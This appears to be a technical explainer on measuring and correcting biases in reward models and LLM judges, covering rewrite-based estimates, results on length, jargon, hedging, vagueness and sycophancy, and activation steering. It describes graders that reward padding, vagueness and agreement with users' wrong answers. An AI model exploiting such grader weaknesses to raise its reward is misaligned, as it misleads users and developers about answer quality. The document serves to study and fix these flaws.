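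Another method is to rewrite a text once in each direction and compare the two rewrites. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 120 conference papers in opposite directions, for instance with more formal or plainer technical language. LLM reviewers scored both versions slightly higher than the original, on average by 0.14 points for the formal version and 0.03 for the plainer one. Comparing only the plainer version with the original would suggest that the reviewers favoured plain language, but the formal version scored 0.11 points higher than the plainer one.

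### Testing RATE

Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the true effect. In the vowel experiment, they took reviews that started with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of the words. The true effect of the initial vowel on the score from the reward model FsfairX should stay near zero. The naive estimate, which is the average score of the vowel reviews minus that of the other reviews, became increasingly negative. So did the single-rewrite estimate, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

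The single-rewrite estimate gets worse because its errors no longer cancel. If tidying a text raises its score by g points, a single rewrite understates the effect by g for responses with the attribute and overstates it by g for responses without it. These errors cancel when both groups are equally large and equally untidy, but here only one group had typos.

The second test replaced the reward model with a DistilBERT model trained to recognise positive sentiment, whose output should hardly depend on a review's length. Reber and colleagues assembled several sets of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first set, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of the effect of length closely followed the correlation between length and positive sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave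 estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, unlike RATE's.

In a third test, where the true effect was unknown, Reber and colleagues made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity in a set of rated responses. They expected the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score to stay the same. The naive estimate rose, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, with RATE's varying less.

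These results support the method, although typos are an easy case. GPT-4o nearly always corrects them whatever else it changes, so the first assumption is almost guaranteed to hold.

On actual reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly a result of naive measurement. They also compared FsfairX with a model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the length bias improved less than it first appeared to, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

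Some of the paper's examples, from a dataset of long answers to everyday questions, suggest how the difference arises. GPT-4o lengthened four short answers, then shortened them again. On ArmoRM, the longer versions scored on average 0.029 higher than the originals but only 0.004 higher than the reshortened versions, so most of the gain remained after shortening. One original was written in lower case with loose punctuation, which GPT-4o tidied, so better writing may explain more of the gain than length does. Four answers are too few to estimate the effect.

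### Grading the edit

Comparing a version with the attribute and a version without it doesn't show how the score changes with the amount. For that, one can write several versions of each answer:

| Hedges | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | The answer is Canberra. |
| 1 | I think the answer is Canberra. |
| 2 | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. |
| 3 | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is probably Canberra. |

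Plotting the average score over many questions against the number of hedges gives a dose-response curve for text. Suppose the averages are 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 for zero to three hedges. The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.31 points per hedge, but the first hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points and each later one by only 0.1. A grader that took off 0.31 points for every hedge would have the same slope, so it helps to report the whole curve. Wang and colleagues found this kind of levelling off for formatting, where one more element added less to the score of a response that already had a dozen than the average effect per element would suggest.

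The confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues appended to answers provide a ready-made scale. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, made a sycophancy scale by repeated rewriting. They had a language model make a neutral response more sycophantic three times in succession, then did the same in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3. The rank correlation between the level and an LLM judge's sycophancy score was 0.887, so the order is fairly reliable. Politeness, hedging and length also shifted somewhat, though length did not rise steadily with the level.

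Bohacek and colleagues used these texts to find sycophancy features inside a language model. The same texts could show how a reward model responds to sycophancy, but the steps between levels may not be equal, and the judge scored the neutral version as already rather sycophantic, so level 0 does not mean no sycophancy. The number of rewrites also grows with the distance from level 0. If rewriting itself raises the reward, the curve will bend upwards at both ends. Comparing +3 with −3, or +1 with −1, avoids this because both versions were rewritten the same number of times.

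### What edits fail to hold fixed

Length is the hardest attribute to isolate, because adding words also adds content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to make pairs for length and four other attributes. In one example, the short answer says that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. If a grader prefers the long version, it may be responding to the added detail rather than the length.

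A second rewrite doesn't solve this. Lengthening adds content and shortening removes it, so the change depends on the direction of the rewrite, contrary to RATE's first assumption. Once the rewriter has shortened a long answer, it also has no access to what it removed. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data explains that the website Digg once looked far better than its rival. After GPT-4o shortened and then lengthened it, the text included the remark that moving between the two "was quite a journey". For answers that start out long, RATE may therefore measure the value of new padding instead of the original detail. This weakens the case that length bias is mostly an artefact, because padding could have a small effect even if length as policies actually produce it has a larger one.

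The type of padding matters too. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) lengthened responses to test questions before an automated system based on a language model scored them. Adding a sentence about the skill being tested made the responses 14% longer, and rephrasing the scenario made them 77% longer, but neither changed the average score. Repeating the whole response lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant instead had a language model rephrase answers at greater length while keeping the same meaning. But in their example, "clear" evidence becomes "irrefutable", which also makes the claim more confident.

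Other attributes overlap too. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a language model rewrote comments to sound more receptive to the other person while keeping each comment's verdict, such as "You're in the wrong". The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on measures of social sycophancy. An instruction to make an answer less sycophantic could therefore remove warmth, agreement or both, and these may affect the reward differently. Edits can also go wrong when a text doesn't have the attribute at all. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about folding them so they were "annoyingly the same size". They look for such cases by hand and acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

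The rewriter's own style also remains in both versions. RATE removes that style's direct effect on the score, but the estimate still describes how the attribute affects a grader's score in text written by GPT-4o, and the policy under training may write quite differently. The choice of rewriter can change the estimate considerably. Li and colleagues had two models rewrite the same papers to place more or less emphasis on the reported evidence. Under the standard review instructions, the average gap between the two versions was 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and 0.63 when Opus 4.8 did. An instruction such as "more emphasis" doesn't specify how large the edit should be, so effects measured with different rewriters are not directly comparable.

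## What text edits find in current reward models and LLM judges

Two studies cover most of the attributes but define a fault differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same edited pairs to graders and to people, and looked for features that the graders favoured more than the people did. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers and checked whether an edit made a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

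Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer twice, as in RATE, so the graders compared two rewrites. Four graders were reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of public preference data. The other three were prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

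The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a grader picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the grader and the human majority pick different versions. A grader can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people pick the longer answer on half the questions and a grader picks it on the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree every time. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

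Fein and colleagues tested the 2023 DeBERTa model and four newer reward models. The table shows their results for length, hedging and agreement. The second and third columns give the share of mathematics problems on which a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one. The last two columns combine results from four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
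|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

### Formatting and jargon

The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, the highest skew of the five features. But people chose it about as often, and models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs, the lowest rate of the five. The paper's instruction for removing structure is unclear because the appendix repeats the one for removing sycophancy in its place, probably by mistake.

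Reward models seem to miss many cases in which users prefer a shorter answer with no more formatting. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pairs of unedited chat answers in which the user rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the user on 32.8% of these pairs on average (range 20.3% to 50.7%). This does not prove that reward models like length and formatting more than people do, because the study kept only pairs in which the user voted against the longer answer. If two users in three prefer the longer answer and the rest have different tastes, a reward model that always follows the majority would disagree with the user on every selected pair.

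The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs, about as often as they would have if they had chosen independently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace such gaps to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

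The jargon figures fit this explanation poorly. At 47.5%, the reward models are closer to the annotators of the training data (54.4%) than to the people in the experiment (20.9%), so they have hardly amplified the pattern in that data. The people in the experiment may have noticed the jargon more than the annotators did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out when little else differs between two answers.

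### Why the sign of length bias changes

On questions from Chatbot Arena, the same reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Fein and colleagues found the opposite preference in newer reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each mathematics problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong solution of similar length. Llama then expanded the correct solution to nearly three times its length. A reward model unaffected by length should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether or not it has been expanded.

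With the verbose version, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. It could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, so the gain must come from the expansion. The accuracy of the four newer models fell by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues note that these models' developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and suggest that the developers overcorrected.

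The training data can't be the whole explanation, because closely related models behave differently on other tasks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, from the same series as the three Skywork models in the table, agreed with the user on only 22.9% of the chat pairs that Liu and colleagues collected. It picked the longer, more formatted answer in the other 77.1%. A longer answer to an open question can cover more points, but extra words add little to a complete solution to a mathematics problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. That result is a correlation, and harder problems may need longer solutions.

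The sign of the length effect also depends on how it is measured. On RewardBench 2, score correlated positively with length for all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, from 0.27 to 0.61. These figures pool different prompts and do not control for quality. Among 64 sampled solutions to the same mathematics problem, the correlation for the four newer models was between −0.02 and 0.03. The models that penalised the verbose rewrites therefore hardly responded to length in ordinary solutions.

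There are at least two possible reasons. The penalty may apply only to solutions that are much longer than usual, or the reward models may be penalizing something else the rewriting introduced. Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Shortening the verbose solutions again and scoring the results would help to do so. Until then, a length preference measured on one kind of prompt is weak evidence about another, and a developer would do best to test on the prompts and answer lengths the policy will encounter.

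### Hedging and vagueness

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of short answers to questions from four datasets covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. When only the correct answer was hedged, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

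On mathematics, the four newer models almost always gave an answer a lower score with the hedge, whether the answer was right or wrong. The hedge raised the score of only 0.7% to 5.6% of wrong answers.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on the general-knowledge questions, where it scored 62.6% of wrong answers higher with the hedge. For correct answers, it scored the plain version higher 84.6% of the time on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 23.5% of the time on the others. This is close to the desired behaviour, so a reward model need not penalise every hedge. However, the test is limited because it uses a single phrase, and the answers are so short that the phrase makes up most of the text.

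Vagueness seems to have the opposite effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half. The LLM judges also differed from people most on vagueness and length. It may seem strange that graders reward vague answers but penalise uncertain ones, but the two edits change different things:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
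| Plain | Exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. | Exercise supports health in many ways. |
| Hedged | I'm not entirely sure, but I think exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. | I'm not entirely sure, but I think exercise supports health in many ways. |

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers like the two in the top row. Their vague answers are fully confident, as in "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Fein and colleagues compared answers like the two in the left column, which are equally specific. A grader that scores the vague, plain answer highest would produce both results. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. A hedge, by contrast, makes it explicit that the answer may be wrong.

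The evidence on vagueness is weaker than the evidence on hedging. GPT-4o was instructed to touch on a wider range of topics without going into detail for the vague version, and to go deeper into one topic at about the same length for the specific version. The reward models may therefore have been responding to breadth. In the paper's main example, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose, and these reward models strongly favour structure. The questions were about research on language processing, and because the topic required expertise, the human votes came from three of the paper's authors, who knew what the experiment was testing.

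### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user by editing the prompt but not the responses. They added a line such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's message and checked which answer scored highest. When the suggested answer was wrong, the five models scored it highest on 24% to 63% of the questions where they had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

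The highest figure, for DeBERTa, probably overstates the effect of the suggestion. DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics is close to chance, so some of its correct answers without the suggestion were likely lucky guesses that a small change could easily reverse. This problem hardly affects the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which was much more accurate but followed 58.3% of wrong suggestions, along with 99.6% of correct ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B distinguished between them better, following 23.7% of wrong suggestions and 95.9% of correct ones. Results also varied by subject, with Skywork-Llama-8B following 51.0% of wrong suggestions on mathematics but only 11.7% on general knowledge.

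Even the order of a neutral list of options in the prompt can affect the scores. Fein and colleagues wrote questions that ended with four possible answers and moved the correct one from first to last. On mathematics, this changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points. Overall, the newer models tended to favour the first option, while DeBERTa tended to favour the last.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a different kind of sycophancy. Their questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and GPT-4o rewrote the answers to validate the user's view and echo their language. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. The LLM judges chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

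The reward models' low rate is compatible with the results of Fein and colleagues. A reward model may not favor a flattering tone in general, yet still accept a wrong answer because the user proposed it. Developers therefore need to test for both. Although reward models and people had similar rates, they picked different versions in 40.6% of pairs.

### Searching for preferences that nobody has listed

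These tests can find only the features that researchers thought to include. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose preferences a reward model might have and refine them over several rounds. They report that the search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

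In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make such proposals. The model reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests a behaviour in the higher-scoring one that might raise its score. They tested each suggestion with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. They then trained the model further, using suggestions that passed both tests as good examples and suggestions that failed as bad ones.

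In one case, the suggested behaviour was answering directly before giving context, and the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but that response had said that cattle have wings, so the added sentence also supplied a correct answer. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. This move is the better test because it left the content almost unchanged.

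Testing in both directions partly guards against the side effects of rewriting. If rewriting raised every score, the addition test would pass but the removal test would fail. However, any change in the predicted direction counts as a success, however small, so a quarter of the suggestions would pass both tests if the edits moved scores up or down at random. An explainer built on Qwen3-4B did better than GPT-4o, with 41% to 48% of its suggestions passing both tests, depending on the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

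To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept suggestions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, then grouped them into six types:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- restating details from the user's message
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
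- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

Some of these findings add little, because the instruction that He and colleagues gave GPT-4o for the first training examples already named unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. The preference for related topics is more informative, because it resembles the breadth that Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models rewarded in vague answers.

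The last type suggests that the hedging penalty Fein and colleagues measured may apply only to certain kinds of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" and "roughly 80–90% confidence" both express uncertainty, but the second gives the reader more information and may sound more expert. A separate analysis of 100 pairs also suggested that RM-Mistral-7B favours responses that point out missing information or a false premise. However, Fein and colleagues tested other reward models, and He and colleagues do not report how much each type changes the score.

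### Using the edits to correct a reward model

If edited pairs reveal an unwanted preference, training on similar pairs can help remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

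| Feature | Change in how often the reward models choose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

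All five preferences became weaker, but agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so they had no excess preference for either to remove. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, the reward models may have learned to dislike its style, but that would not explain these results, since both versions in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites.

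He et al. used the same approach with the types of bias their explainer found. As a control, they trained a second copy of each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of reward hacking, the targeted pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training of any kind. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on a benchmark of judge biases, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for the control.

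Liu and colleagues avoid retraining. BiasReducer does not search for new biases but chooses among seven fixed attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It learns from natural differences between responses and, for every attribute except hedging, from text edits as well. From these it estimates a direction C in the hidden state that varies with the attribute. It then changes the reward head w to

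w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, moving the hidden state along C no longer affects the score. A smaller λ removes only part of the effect. For each new set of responses, BiasReducer selects the attributes that appear to influence the scores most, and it doesn't need data on which responses people prefer. The selected attributes varied between datasets and reward models, and applying one fixed correction everywhere worked less well.

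On the 1,000 chat pairs, the corrections raised average agreement with users from 32.8% to 50.8%. This figure is a poor measure of overall quality, because a grader that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. A better test is to train a policy on the corrected scores. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model. The policy's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original scores, but only to 285 with the corrected ones. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated answer quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original scores and 4.53 with the corrected ones. For a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correction also led to shorter answers (291 words against 318), with almost no difference in quality.

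## How to steer a reward model and read the dose-response curve

If the score of an answer falls as a researcher adds more of the hedging direction v, the reward model penalises whatever v represents. The library that Nadaf wrote measures this in three steps:

1. Take pairs of responses to the same prompts, one with the concept and one without it, and compute v as the average difference between their activations at the last token after a chosen layer.
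2. Take a response and run it through the model as far as the chosen layer. Add αv to the activation at the last token, run the remaining layers and record the score.
3. Repeat with other doses α and other responses, then plot the change in score against the dose.

Nadaf uses six doses from −2 to 2 and fits a straight line, whose slope is the change in reward per unit of dose. Adding a squared term shows whether the curve bends:

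r(α) − r(0) = β₁α + β₂α²

β₁ is the slope at dose zero. If β₁ is positive, a negative β₂ means each further unit of dose adds less than the one before. Fitting the curve for each prompt and averaging the coefficients gives the overall slope and curvature. Resampling the prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the averages each time shows how much they depend on the choice of prompts. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, uses 10,000 such draws. The effect can also go the other way on some prompts without this showing in the average, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of such cases as well as a slope fitted to seven doses.

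Testing a single dose can be misleading. Pinto compared how steering affected language models in ordinary chat and when the same models worked as agents with tools. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, steering affected the agent more than the chat model at some doses and less at others. Someone who tried only one dose could have reached either conclusion, depending on the dose. Pinto therefore requires at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest.

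### Steering at the reward head

The simplest place to steer is just before the reward head, where the score is r(h) = w·h + b. Adding αv to the hidden state h gives

r(h + αv) = w·(h + αv) + b = r(h) + α(w·v)

Each unit of dose changes the score by w·v, so the dose-response curve is a straight line for any v, even a random vector.

If v keeps its original length, the slope is also the average reward of the texts with the concept minus the average reward of the texts without it. Here is an example with only two numbers in the hidden state, w = (2, 1) and b = 0:

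| Contrast texts | Mean hidden state | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (1.0, 0.5) | 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Without the concept | (0.4, 0.7) | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.5 |
| Difference | v = (0.6, −0.2) | 1.0 |

The slope is w·v = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0, the same as the difference in mean reward.

Steering at this point therefore gives no more information than scoring the contrast texts and subtracting. If the texts are hedged and plain versions of the same answers, the slope is the average effect of the text edit, including the seven extra words. If they are unedited responses, such as samples from a policy sorted by whether they hedge, the slope is the unadjusted difference between the two groups, confounded by whatever else differs between them.

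The identity also shows how the choice of contrast texts can distort the slope. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven biases in prompted judges and steered along the directions for three of them. To include only cases in which the bias had occurred, they computed the directions from pairs in which the edit had moved the judge's score the expected way, past a threshold of two points. At a linear reward head, the same selection would inflate the slope, because the slope would be the average gap over pairs chosen for their large gaps.

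The slope w·v is the same for every response, so resampling the scored prompts would give a confidence interval of zero width. The uncertainty comes from v, so estimating that uncertainty requires resampling the contrast pairs.

Nadaf scales v to length 1, so the slope equals the length of w times the cosine similarity between v and w. The measurements on the Skywork model fit this well, with the slope divided by the cosine falling between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts that Nadaf tested. By default, the library steers at the last layer, where almost any direction gives a nearly straight line at small doses. Nadaf takes the straight lines on the Skywork model as a strong sign that it represents the concepts linearly, but a curve's shape is informative only if the model does further computation after the intervention.

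### The final normalisation

In most reward models, one step remains between the last layer and the reward head. The model normalises the hidden state, commonly by dividing it by its root mean square, rms(h), which is the square root of the average of the squared entries. The score is then w·h / rms(h) + b. This bends the curve even if nothing else does. Take w = (2, 1), h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and b = 0:

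| Dose | Steered hidden state | Score without normalisation | rms | Score with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 10 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 12 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | (8, 4) | 20 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| 20 | (23, 4) | 50 | 16.51 | 3.03 |
| 100 | (103, 4) | 210 | 72.89 | 2.88 |

After normalisation, the score depends only on the hidden state's direction. It is highest at dose 5, where the hidden state is (8, 4) and points the same way as w. Larger doses turn the hidden state past w towards v, and the score falls towards w·v / rms(v), which is 2.83. (The score at dose 0 is also 2.83, but only by coincidence.) A curve that rises and then falls therefore doesn't prove that the reward model favours a moderate amount of the concept.

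*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a general version of this for transformers. As the dose grows, steering every token at any layer pushes the output toward a limit that depends on v but not on the prompt. In a reward model, a large enough dose would give every response almost the same score.

Normalisation also changes the slope at small doses. Moving h along its own direction only makes it longer, and normalisation removes the extra length. What remains is the part of v perpendicular to h, written v⊥ below:

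slope at dose zero = w·v⊥ / rms(h)

In the example, v⊥ is (0.64, −0.48) and the slope is 0.80 / 3.54 = 0.23. The slope now varies between responses and no longer has to equal the gap between the contrast texts. Computing v from the normalised hidden states and adding it after the normalisation restores the exact equality.

### Steering at earlier layers

If a researcher adds v halfway through the model, the later layers process the changed activation, and the result can differ from the effect of the text edit. Suppose hedged answers score 0.8 points lower than their plain versions on average, but adding the whole of v to the plain answers at layer 16 lowers their scores by only 0.5. The direction reproduces five eighths of the edit's effect. The rest may depend on other tokens, or on differences between answers that averaging removes. If the curve levels off as the researcher adds more of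 v, it could mean that the reward model penalises two hedges little more than one. But every later layer normalises its input, so the curve may also level off for other directions of the same length.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering typically worked in only one layer or a few. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best layer also varies between concepts. They narrowed the search for layers using the average cosine similarity between the contrast pairs' activation differences, which measures how well the pairs agree. This cut the number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average across three model families.

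Robertson and colleagues wanted the strongest possible effect on generated text, whereas someone testing a reward model wants an accurate estimate of the effect. Picking the layer with the largest change in reward would overstate the effect, since one of 32 layers may show a large change by chance. Xu and colleagues instead chose the layer where biased and unbiased inputs were easiest to tell apart. Another safeguard is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the slope on another, or to report the slope at every layer.

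A flat curve is weak evidence that a reward model ignores a concept, because steering, unlike a text edit, depends on finding a good direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between the effect of steering and a measure of how accessible a concept is to a linear method. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in some language models, and could not tell whether the models represented the concept non-linearly or the direction was poor.

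Researchers also have to decide which tokens to steer. Nadaf changes only the last token, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add v at every token of the prompt. A hedge at the start of an answer can affect the activations of the tokens after it, so steering the whole response may imitate a hedged text more closely. But it also makes the total intervention larger for longer responses, which could be mistaken for an effect of length.

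### Steering a prompted judge

A prompted judge produces probabilities for the next token instead of a score from a reward head. That token might be "A" or "B" when the judge compares two responses, or a grade from 1 to 10. Recording only the verdict would miss most small effects, because a change in probability often leaves the verdict the same.

For a choice between A and B, a better measure is the log-odds, log(P(A) / P(B)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the difference between the two rewards, so it is the closest equivalent to a reward model's score. Bigelow and colleagues steered language models towards personas such as a narcissist and asked them, yes or no, whether they would say certain things. The log-odds changed roughly in proportion to the dose, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability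 of 95% only to 98%. A slope measured in probability would therefore make the judge seem less sensitive on pairs where it was already confident.

Behaviour changed linearly with dose only between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others.

When a judge outputs a grade, one can measure the expected score, which is the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. If a judge gives 7 with probability 0.60 and 8 with probability 0.40, the expected score is 7.40. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48, the expected score rises to 7.48, although the most likely grade is still 7. The curve must level off near the ends of the scale whichever concept is steered, so responses with middling grades give the most useful slopes.

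### Units for the dose

The effect of a dose depends on the length of v. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the unscaled concept vectors for the language model Gemma 3 27B have an average length of 4,664, so a dose of 1 moves the activation by that distance on average. If the vectors are first scaled to unit length, the same dose moves it by only 1. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) concludes that a model's tolerance for steering depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. In one of its examples, the model tolerated a dose of 3 for autonomy, but the same dose for deference made its output collapse. The deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so either the direction or the size of the change could explain the difference.

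Activations also differ in size between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives typical lengths of about 75 at one layer of a small language model and 188 two layers later. A vector of length 75 would be as long as a typical activation at the earlier layer, but only two fifths as long as one at the later layer.

Doses are easier to compare when they are measured in one of two units. The first is the class gap, which is the distance between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. If v keeps its original length, a dose of 1 is one class gap. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors unscaled so that the data determine the size of the dose. The second unit is the standard deviation of activations along v across natural responses.

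Suppose hedged answers average 6 along the direction, plain answers average 2, and natural responses have a standard deviation of 2. The class gap is then 4 units, or two standard deviations. If the reward falls by 0.2 per unit, it falls by 0.8 per class gap and 0.4 per standard deviation. It helps to report both because the class gap depends on how strongly the contrast texts hedge, while the standard deviation depends on how often the natural responses hedge.

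The choice of unit can change the result of a comparison. Pinto measured the dose at which steering reached half of its full effect. This dose was lower in the agent than in chat by 886 units for Gemma-3-12B, but by only 12 units for one of the tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The proportions were almost identical, with the agent needing 62% of the chat dose in one case and 63% in the other. Comparing slopes across reward models also requires a common unit for the reward, such as the typical gap in reward between a better and a worse response.

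### Angle and length

Even with a sensible unit, the same dose can affect two responses differently. Suppose one activation has length 50, another has length 150, and both are perpendicular to v. Adding a vector of length 50 along v turns the shorter activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, but turns the longer one by only 18 degrees and makes it 5% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the change in an activation's angle or the change in its length matters. They trained classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven language models. The classifiers did about as well when they scaled every activation to length 1, but classifiers given only the length were close to chance. These concepts therefore seem to lie mainly in the angle.

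This suggests setting the dose separately for each activation, so that all of them reach the same cosine similarity γ with the concept direction. For a direction of length 1 and an activation with length ℓ and cosine c, the required dose is

α = ℓ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For the two activations above, reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes doses of 50 and 150.

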